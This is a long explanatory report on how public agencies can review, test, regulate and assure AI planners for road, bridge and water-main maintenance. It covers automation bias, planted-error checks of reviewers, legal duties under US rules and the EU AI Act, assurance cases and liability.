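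Counting the road segments that stay in poor condition can help. Minnesota's transportation department reports that the state's asset management plan called for annual tracking of segments that had been in poor condition for more than five years, so that planners would consistently consider them (MnDOT, 2021). In the example, this count would grow steadily even though each year's programme looked much like the last.

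### Approving bad recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the system didn't flag. A maintenance reviewer could approve an unnecessary renewal or overlook a failing bridge's absence from the list. The second error is easier to make if the screen shows only the recommended projects.

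Most of the experiments come from other professions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a general experiment on AI advice, participants overrode wrong advice 40 percent of the time, the same rate as the invented reviewers above.

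Engineers might do better than this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and several of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the answer. However, the participants in the mammogram experiment were radiologists reading mammograms, so engineers' expertise may not protect them.

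How many errors engineers catch also depends on their working conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that people are less prone to automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, a preprint, argues that human oversight fails wherever it is "specified without being sized". For example, an engineer who has to review 200 projects in an eight-hour day can spend 2.4 minutes on each.

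### Rejecting good recommendations

Reviewers can also trust a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion when it follows from seeing the system make mistakes. The best field evidence on public officials comes from restaurant inspectors in Boston, whom Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, studied for eight weeks in 2016. (An earlier version, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), names the city.)

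Each inspector ranked the restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. The city then mixed the inspector's top choices with those of two algorithms, in random order. One algorithm used only the average number of past violations, and the other also used reviews and other data from Yelp. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points of violations, weighted by seriousness. The algorithms' choices averaged about 5 points more, and the simple algorithm did as well as the complicated one.

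But inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own. Glaeser and colleagues looked for good reasons, such as shorter journeys, more overdue inspections or more serious violations, and found little sign of any. The inspectors seem to have preferred their own rules of thumb. Dislike of machines probably doesn't explain it, because the city hadn't told them that an algorithm had chosen the extra restaurants. In the published version, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) give the inspectors more credit, saying that they overrode recommendations partly to serve other objectives, though still without improving the results.

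The comparison covers only the 361 restaurants that inspectors visited out of the 1,042 on their lists, though the researchers doubt that the missing restaurants explain the whole gap. Past violations may also partly reflect how strict earlier inspectors were.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, found that 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. The other 90 percent did worse than the algorithm, and most of them did no better than chance. An agency should therefore measure each reviewer separately, because an average could hide an excellent one.

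The benefit of a few good overrides may also outweigh the harm from many poor ones. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) studies caseworkers who assign people to housing programmes. In its model, most overrides gain little but a rare one gains a great deal, for example by averting an immediate danger. If one of the four bad projects that reviewers stop would have diverted money from a bridge close to collapse, stopping it could justify losing all 19 good projects. An agency that judged its reviewers only by how often they were right would miss that benefit.

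### When explanations help

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested explanations on people doing their normal work. Siemens factory workers made 9,600 checks of electronic products for defects, and 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Everyone saw an AI score. Half the groups also saw a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the score. Applying their error rates to the 200 projects gives a rough idea of the range:

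| Reviewers with the error rates of | Bad projects that pass, of 10 | Good projects lost, of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 1.4 | 12 |
| Factory workers, with heatmap | 0.3 | 3 |
| Radiologists, score only | 4.2 | 52 |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 4.9 | 34 |

With heatmaps, the factory workers accepted more correct advice and rejected more wrong advice. The radiologists also accepted more correct advice, but they accepted slightly more wrong advice too. Without heatmaps, both groups were less accurate than the AI alone, even with its advice, on a measure that weights normal and defective cases equally. The factory workers scored 88.6 percent and the AI 95.6 percent. But the radiologists found 90 percent of the lesions, compared with 71 percent for the AI alone. A hospital might accept more false alarms in exchange, and so might an agency that fears missing a dangerous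 bridge.

The factory result probably depends on how easy the check was. Workers had a picture of a faultless product beside them and needed about five seconds to see whether the highlighted part was defective. *Trusting the Tool* reports the same pattern in earlier research, where explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations in ordinary language and 40 percent without explanations, a difference well within chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also found no benefit, and explanations that used examples made people rely more on wrong advice.

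An explanation such as "deferred to reduce long-term cost" is harder to check than a repair recommended for a crack in a photograph. The nearest study of people reviewing a whole plan comes from nursing. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom plan shifts. Participants received six suggested changes to a month's rota and accepted about 4.5 of them, with or without explanations. Eye tracking showed that explanations made them look more at the suggestions and less at the rota, whose share of viewing time fell from 71 to 64 percent. The study is small and didn't measure whether the decisions were right, but a reviewer who looks less at the plan is less likely to notice that its parts are inconsistent.

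### A review that can be tested

Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI law, argues that authorities should test whether human oversight prevents harm and not rely on it if it doesn't. A maintenance agency could run such a test as part of its normal review.

Engineers would record their own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation, as the Boston inspectors did. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance. Engineers don't have time to do this for every asset, so each could judge a random sample of 30, and a small team could draft a five-year programme for one district. The agency could also combine the engineers' judgements with the AI's instead of giving either side a veto. *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* suggests that combining them may reduce ethnic bias, based on assessments of 2,000 job candidates.

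The agency would then plant errors in the programme and remove them before any money moves. Reviewers should know that some are there, but not which. Each of their tasks needs its own errors:

| Task | Planted error | What a reviewer needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting bad data | Two bridges have swapped inspection histories | Photographs, dates and earlier ratings |
| Adding local knowledge | A road is due for resurfacing a year before the main under it is dug up | Other departments' plans |
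| Judging one project | A light repair for a deck that needs replacing | The full inspection report and a site visit |
| Judging the programme | One district's renewals slip by a year, every year | Past deferrals and a backlog forecast by district |

If reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent. If they catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 30 to 50 percent, so the agency will need to combine results from several reviews. Even reviewers who catch all 20 could still miss one error in seven over the long run. The results should be reported by task, because a reviewer who finds every swapped record may never notice the slipping district. Planted errors are also likely to be more obvious than real ones, so the measured rate is probably too high. The order of projects should vary between reviewers, because people tire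 as they work. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that inspectors cite 3.2 percent fewer violations with each further inspection in a day.

Engineers should give a reason whenever they override a recommendation. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Analytics with a Side of Discretion* calls for "documented exceptions" in health inspections. If ten engineers reject projects because the traffic counts are out of date, the agency knows what to fix. But if rejecting a project means writing a paragraph and approving one takes a click, tired reviewers will approve projects to avoid the writing. The agency should therefore ask for equally long reasons for a random sample of approvals.

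The agency should also log changes to the planner's inputs. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research in a police department and a criminal court where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible places instead of removing it. An engineer who can't add a bridge to the list by overriding the planner might lower the bridge's condition rating so that the planner recommends it.

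Finally, the agency has to follow up both accepted and rejected projects. If it checks only the rejections, it will learn about the 19 lost projects but not the six bad ones that passed. In the example, site visits to 30 of the 177 approved projects would have about a one in three chance of missing all six, so this too takes several years. The follow-up will not happen unless somebody is assigned to do it. The Caltrans Inspector General found that final cost estimates for California's pavement projects had risen 48 percent above the initial ones, and that the department lacked a process for comparing estimated with actual costs.

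### What the screen has to show

A reviewer needs to know how certain the planner's forecasts are, but may not be able to tell from a shaded band, the usual way of drawing uncertainty. Rollwagen and colleagues showed people forecasts with a band that was wider on less certain days. When they asked which days were the most or least certain, average scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.50, where 1 means naming exactly the right days. The same people scored at least 0.94 when asked which days needed action. The band also lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Because they mostly couldn't read the uncertainty, this drop may not have been a sensible response to it.

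Expressing uncertainty as counts may work better. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study of skin cancer screening in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when it gave its uncertainty as frequencies. A maintenance screen could show that a main bursts within five years in 12 of 100 simulated futures, or in 30 of 100 if the pipe is ageing as fast as the worst plausible model predicts.

The reviewer should also see the best programme that leaves out the project in question. Suppose the planner's programme prevents 40 units of failure cost and the best one without a certain main prevents 39.8. The gap is far smaller than any likely model error, so a modest local reason is enough to drop the main. If the best programme without the main prevents only 25, the reviewer needs a very good reason to drop it.

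Next to the funded projects, the screen should list what the planner deferred, how many times it has deferred each asset, and the forecast backlog in five and ten years. The National Academies call the ability to show the consequences of deferred investment key to strategic decisions. The forecast should also show who bears the risk, by district and type of user. In the bridge-deck example, everyone waiting for an overdue renewal lives or works along a quiet road, which a citywide average would not show.

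### Choices that are not technical

Inspection records cannot show how much weight a planner should give to long detours. Suppose two bridges would cost the same to renew and are equally likely to close. One carries 20,000 vehicles a day and has a 2-kilometre detour, while the other carries 400 and has a 40-kilometre detour. Closing the first would add 40,000 vehicle-kilometres a day and closing the second 16,000, so a planner that minimises total extra driving renews the first. If very long detours count three times as much, because an ambulance might have to take them, the second bridge scores 48,000 and comes first. Inspection records also cannot show how much extra weight to give poorer districts, where fewer people may have a car or the money to repair one.

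Engineers can calculate how each weight would affect spending and risk. People the public can remove, such as a council or an elected board, should choose the weights openly before the planner runs. A weight of one is also a choice, even if it is the software's default. The Texas method at least put a district's weights in writing. When reviewers apply their own weights through overrides, or a mayor later demands work in every ward, as in Flint, nobody has to say what others will lose from the change.

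Chicago illustrates both sides of the argument about local discretion. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CDOT Aldermanic Menu Program Audit* (2017) describes a programme that gives each alderman $1.32 million a year for streets, alleys and similar work in their ward. The aldermen choose the projects, using what the audit calls limited data from the transport department. Each ward gets the same sum, although wards differ in size and condition. In 2015, the funding covered between 15 and 88 percent of what the auditors calculated each ward needed, according to DNAinfo (2017). The inspector general wanted a long-term plan for the whole city.

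The aldermen's defenders also had some good arguments. Governing reports that Alderman Joe Moore objected to handing the money to "unaccountable city bureaucrats". He let residents vote on possible projects, which gave them a say that a citywide ranking would not. People who live on a street also know things about it that surveys don't record. The gap between wards came largely from a fixed rule, the equal split, so the audit doesn't prove that aldermen favoured their friends.

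An override made for a good local reason can look the same on paper as one made to favour a well-connected councillor. Boston moved its restaurant inspectors to a new ward every two years, partly to keep them from growing too close to the businesses they inspected, although this meant losing some local knowledge. Reviewers also may not correct unfairness in the planner itself. In an experiment by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow an AI's advice on hiring and lending whether or not the AI had been designed to be fair.

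An agency can limit the danger by letting engineers override recommendations for factual reasons, such as a wrong rating or a planned closure, and sending disputes about weights back to the council. It can also publish the overrides by district. If engineers replaced 23 rejected projects and 8 of the replacements went to a district with a tenth of the assets, chance alone would produce a share that large in only about one in 800 reviews. A flood in that district might explain it, and the engineers' recorded reasons would show whether anyone had mentioned one.

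## Which laws, standards and assurance methods apply?

Most laws on infrastructure maintenance predate learned planners and apply regardless of what software an agency uses. They require plans, data and responsible officials, but very few require proof that a maintenance policy makes good decisions.

### Duties that hold for any software

In the United States, *Asset Management Plans* (2016), Part 515 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires every state transportation department to have a risk-based plan for the pavements and bridges of the National Highway System, the country's main road network. The plan must cover at least ten years. The department must identify deterioration models, list the possible types of work with their unit costs, and meet its condition targets at the lowest practicable life-cycle cost. It must also assess the main risks, including extreme weather, and forecast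 its yearly costs and funding. The head of the department must approve the plan and make it public.

If a state doesn't meet these duties, the maximum federal share of its National Highway Performance Program projects drops to 65 percent for that year. On a $10 million project that would normally get 80 percent, the state's share would rise from $2 million to $3.5 million.

Part 515 also sets minimum standards for bridge and pavement management systems, which would probably cover a learned planner used as one. The state needs documented procedures for forecasting deterioration, comparing the life-cycle benefits and costs of different actions (including no action), and recommending programmes within the budget. DDMAC's actors give only a probability for each action, so a state would have to compare benefits and costs separately. The planner for 68,800 stretches of pavement fits the rule better,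 because it estimates the long-run improvement per dollar for each treatment.

However, no federal official has to test these systems. FHWA certifies each state's planning processes and checks every year that the state is following its plan, but Part 515 exempts the management systems from certification. The yearly check is explicitly not an approval of the plan's strategies. A state could therefore pass the check every year using a planner that nobody has backtested.

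The yearly check could still limit what a planner does. FHWA prefers evidence that the past year's spending on each type of work was reasonably consistent with the plan. Suppose the plan puts 60 percent of the money into preservation, but the planner responds to new inspections by spending only 35 percent on it. The state would have to show that circumstances beyond its reasonable control made the change necessary, and a neural network's new output is unlikely to count as such a circumstance. The agency can avoid having to show this by limiting how far the planner may depart from the published split, or by amending the plan in time for the next review.

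Bridge inspection has its own binding rules in Part 650, which cover bridges on all public roads (Federal Register, 2022). Routine inspections are normally due at least every 24 months, with longer intervals for some low-risk bridges. A planner can't skip a required inspection on the grounds that it would probably yield little information, as the simulated Virginia planner could. The Code of Federal Regulations defines an inspection report as containing recommendations as well as findings, and as naming the team leader responsible. A planner that defers a repair may contradict that named team leader's written advice. An agency can compare the planner's deferrals with the reports' recommendations to find these conflicts before it funds the programme.

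ISO 55001, the international standard for asset management, is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it. It covers how an organisation sets objectives, makes decisions, manages risk and controls outsourced work. An auditor could reasonably ask a utility who approved its switch to a learned planner and how it monitors the planner. A certificate shows that the utility has a sound management system and follows it, but doesn't show whether the planner chooses the right pipes to maintain.

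### Is a planner a "safety component" in the EU?

The European Union's AI Act is binding and sets strict duties for "high-risk" AI systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. One entry covers systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This entry does not include railways, but AI built into rail products can be high-risk under other parts of the Act.

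The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property, or if its failure would put them at risk. Systems used only for efficiency or performance unrelated to safety don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

There is a good case that a renewal planner meets this definition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list six safety functions for critical infrastructure. One is detecting the need for maintenance or inspections when failing to carry them out may directly lead to physical harm. The guidelines' example, a system that detects whether parts are worn and may need replacing, is close to what a renewal planner does.

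The second half of the definition supports the same conclusion, since a planner that keeps passing over a weak bridge could contribute to its collapse. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives a similar example from the rules on consumer products. Software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently counts as a safety component because a fault could cause a fire or an explosion, even if the supplier describes its purpose as efficiency.

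The same draft guidelines also support the case against classifying these planners as high-risk. They exclude systems that only support, inform or optimise and do not directly protect the infrastructure. They also give two examples of predictive maintenance, one for roads and one for gas pipelines, that are not high-risk because other safeguards would still work if the software failed. An agency could argue that inspections, weight limits and emergency closures would likewise prevent a collapse if a planner wrongly deferred maintenance. Even if that argument fails, the European Commission reads the entry as covering only organisations that a member state has designated as critical under a separate directive, so a small utility without that status would be outside it.

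The draft is somewhat inconsistent. It counts software that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as a safety component even though the bridges can be managed without it, but excludes the road-maintenance example partly because the system can function without it. It also dates from May, before the new definition became law. According to its companion volume, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that national authorities will use them as a benchmark anyway.

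Whether a planner counts as high-risk probably depends on what it does. One that schedules sewer flushing, or road resurfacing for a smoother ride, looks like an optimiser. The Virginia planner would be harder to exclude, because its reward counts the expected losses from bridge failures and it decides when to inspect. Its supplier would struggle to claim that efficiency is its only purpose, and inspections are not an independent safeguard if the planner controls them. An agency with critical status would be wise to treat such a planner as high-risk.

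In the European Commission's view, adding a human approval step does not change whether a use falls within Annex III. The Act exempts some minor tasks, but under the draft, most systems that rank cases or make specific recommendations would not qualify. A planner that gives engineers a shortlist would therefore usually face the same duties as one whose allocations take effect by default, although a bad default allocation is much more likely to affect the road.

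### What high-risk status would require

The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that starts using a planner in 2026 therefore has until August 2030 unless it redesigns the planner. It is less clear whether retraining the planner every year would count as a significant change.

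The Act divides duties between the provider, which generally develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). A city that builds and uses its own planner is both. The Act also covers suppliers outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market.

The provider's training and test data must meet quality criteria, such as being representative and as free of errors as possible. These criteria are hard to apply to a planner that learns from simulated histories, because even a million complete, error-free histories can describe bridges unlike the ones the planner will manage. It makes more sense to apply the criteria to the inspection and failure records behind the simulator.

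The provider must also state how accurate the system is. Nobody has a set of correct renewal decisions to check it against, so a single accuracy figure would mean little. The calibration of the failure forecasts, the simulated failure risk and the comparison with the baseline policy would be more useful.

A high-risk system must log its operation automatically, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. This minimum is far too short for maintenance, where the harm from wrongly deferring work may take ten years to appear. An agency should keep each recommendation, its inputs and the software version for as long as the asset is in service.

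The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, and the system's design must let them override or stop it. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of bad recommendations that these overseers must catch, so an agency could comply without testing how many planted errors they catch.

Providers also have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and monitor the system after its release. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring, with a template, by 2 September 2027 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, 2026). A provider that followed the EU's official technical standards would be presumed to comply, but most of those standards don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

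### Voluntary guidance and an exception for railways

US federal guidance on AI in infrastructure is mostly voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, groups risk management under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. It helps an agency organise its questions but sets no pass mark. A 2024 framework from the Department of Homeland Security suggests responsibilities for AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. An agency can make parts of either framework binding on a supplier by writing them into the contract.

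Britain's 2023 white paper on AI left existing regulators to apply general principles, including safety and accountability, without new legal duties. British railways already have a binding rule that could apply to a planner. If a technical, operational or organisational change is significant for safety, the railway must assess its risks and appoint an independent body to review the assessment. Whether a change is significant depends partly on how bad a failure could be, how new the technology is, and how easily the railway can monitor or reverse the change. Putting a learned planner in charge of track renewals would look significant on all of these criteria.

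| Rule or guidance | Force | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 515 | Binding on states | FHWA reviews the plan and the processes, not the software |
| US Part 650 | Binding | Covers inspections, not planning software |
| ISO 55001 | Voluntary unless required by a regulator or contract | Auditor reviews the management system |
| EU AI Act, if high-risk | Binding, from 2 December 2027 | None required before use; the provider assesses itself |
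| EU draft guidelines | Not binding | None |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | None |
| British railway rule | Binding for significant changes | Independent body reviews the risk assessment |

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk infrastructure systems check their own work and declare that it complies. The Act does require outside assessment for some biometric systems.

### How an assurance case works

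An agency that wants more than the legal minimum needs a way to combine different kinds of evidence. An assurance case does this in four parts: a claim, the evidence for it, an argument, and the doubts that could defeat the claim. The argument explains why the evidence is enough, which a list of passed tests doesn't do. For example, the claim might be that a model predicts breaks in plastic mains well. The evidence is a backtest, and the argument is that past accuracy should carry over to the next few years. One doubt is that the records may assign old breaks on steel pipes to the plastic pipes that replaced them, and somebody has to check the records to resolve it.

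The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) applies this idea to machine learning. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting the safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a written argument linking that evidence to the safety requirements. At the verification stage, for example, the team must show that the model meets the requirements on data the developers didn't use in training.

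AMLAS was designed for models that learn from labelled examples. A maintenance planner has none, so its assurance case has to justify the simulator and the reward instead. AMLAS-RL, an extension published in 2025, adapts the method to reinforcement learning and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision. The vehicle is a much easier case than a maintenance planner, because a collision is obvious at once. An agency can use AMLAS-RL to work out where evidence about rare bridge failures belongs in the argument, but it has to get that evidence elsewhere.

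### One claim, worked through

Nobody could test the claim that the planner does not raise the risk of bridge failure under this budget, because the claim doesn't specify the planner's version, the period or the comparison. A better version would be: "Over the next ten years, with $40 million a year, version 3 of the planner will lead to no more expected collapses than the engineers' present programme."

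| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Main doubt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator predicts how many bridges become poor | Backtest on later inspections | Few bridges are poor, and inspectors often differ by a point | Moderate |
| It gives the right chance of collapse in each condition | Failure records and structural calculations | Collapses are very rare, and ratings miss some faults | Weak |
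| In the simulator, the planner causes no more collapses than the engineers | Both programmes run through the same simulated futures | The simulated engineers may not act like the real ones | Potentially strong, but only for the model |
| The result survives errors in the simulator | Stress tests | Nobody included a shared cause, such as a flood | Moderate for known errors |

All four supporting claims must be true. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66 percent.

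The weak second row can decide the result. Suppose the planner leaves 20 more bridges in poor condition than the engineers would. In the earlier example, an agency with 800 bridge-years of experience with poor bridges and no collapses could not rule out a yearly collapse risk as high as 1 in 270 per bridge. At that rate, the 20 bridges would lead to about one extra collapse every 13 or 14 years. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000, they would lead to one every 5,000 years. The agency's records are consistent with both rates, but only the lower one is acceptable.

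The agency can rely less on these unknown probabilities by changing the argument. The table shows the forecast condition of 1,000 bridges in a given year under the engineers' programme and under two possible planners.

| Programme | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 600 | 360 | 40 |
| Planner A | 650 | 312 | 38 |
| Planner B | 700 | 255 | 45 |

Planner A leaves fewer bridges poor than the engineers do, and fewer fair or poor combined (350 instead of 400). As long as the risk of collapse rises as condition worsens, its programme therefore leads to fewer expected collapses, whatever the exact probabilities. Planner B leaves the most bridges in good condition, but five more in poor condition than the engineers do. If good bridges have a negligible risk, Planner B's programme is more dangerous than the engineers' whenever a poor bridge is more than 21 times as likely to collapse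 as a fair one. The agency doesn't know that ratio, so it should require a programme like Planner A's in every year of the plan.

These counts are still forecasts, but unlike the collapse probabilities, they can be checked by inspections in the following years. However, two bridges with the same rating can carry very different risks. A planner could leave as many bridges in poor condition as the engineers do, but leave the ones with cracked welds or washed-out foundations. The agency should therefore make the comparison separately for bridges exposed to floods and for bridges that could collapse if a single part failed. It should also bar the planner from deferring any repair an inspector has marked urgent.

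Unnoticed faults, like the one in the Silver Bridge, weaken the claim less than they might seem to, because the engineers' programme would miss them too. They matter if the engineers happen to remove them through their usual practice. For example, engineers who replace the oldest bridges first may also remove outdated designs with hidden weaknesses, while a planner that works only from ratings would leave those bridges in place.

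### The assessor and the supplier's contract

A supplier that writes its own assurance case has little reason to look hard for flaws in it, so an independent assessor should examine it. The assessor should have had no part in building the planner, be paid the same whatever they conclude, and choose their own tests. Publishing the data also lets outsiders check the results, as they could in Flint.

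How much an assessor can learn depends on the access they get. An assessor who can only submit bridge data and read the recommendations can test some of the planner's behaviour, for example by making one rating worse and seeing whether the bridge moves up the list. An assessor with a copy of the trained policy can run it in their own simulator. They would also need the supplier's simulator, reward and training code to find out whether a better plan was possible in each stress test.

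The agency should secure this access before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier. Confidentiality terms can protect the supplier's trade secrets. The contract should also require the supplier to keep every version of the planner that the agency has used and to give notice before retraining it. A third party can hold a copy of the software in case the supplier goes out of business.

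Under the amended AI Act, an agency that substantially modifies a high-risk planner, or puts an ordinary one to high-risk use, becomes its provider. The original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the agency technical access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so an agency should check for such a statement before buying. An agency that only uses the planner as supplied has no right to the simulator under this provision.

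Outside firms often supply parts of a planner, such as the deterioration model. The provider of a high-risk planner must have a written agreement with each supplier that sets out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the law. The law does not require this agreement for most tools and components released to the public under a free and open-source licence.

### Who answers for a failure

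Suppose an inspector recommends repairing a girder within a year. The planner defers the repair, an official signs the programme, and in the second year the girder fails and injures a driver. The driver would normally sue the agency, because it is responsible for the bridge and software can't be sued.

US governments often have immunity for policy choices, such as how to divide a limited budget, though the rules vary by state. They are much less likely to have it when they break a mandatory duty. An official who weighed an inspector's advice against other needs has plainly made a choice. It is less clear that anyone made a choice when a deferral took effect because nobody objected in time, and it is uncertain how a court would treat such a deferral.

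In England, a highway authority can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to keep the road safe. The court will consider whether the authority knew of the danger or should have known. That defence would be difficult to make if the inspector's recommendation were in the authority's files.

The supplier may also be liable. New EU rules treat software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026, so an injured person can claim from its maker without proving negligence. They still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The failure alone isn't enough to show this, because even when a planner correctly estimates the yearly risk at 0.3 percent, about three in every 1,000 one-year deferrals will end in a failure. Judging whether the estimate was sound requires the records from the time of the decision.

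Contracts often limit what the agency can recover from the supplier. If the limit is the $400,000 licence fee and a collapse costs the agency $50 million, the agency bears more than 99 percent of the loss. It therefore has the strongest reason to insist on an independent assessment, even where no law requires one.

Part 515 already requires the head of a state transportation department to approve the long-term plan. An agency that lets allocations take effect by default should likewise make a named official accountable for each year's deferrals, with enough time to read them and the power to reverse them.
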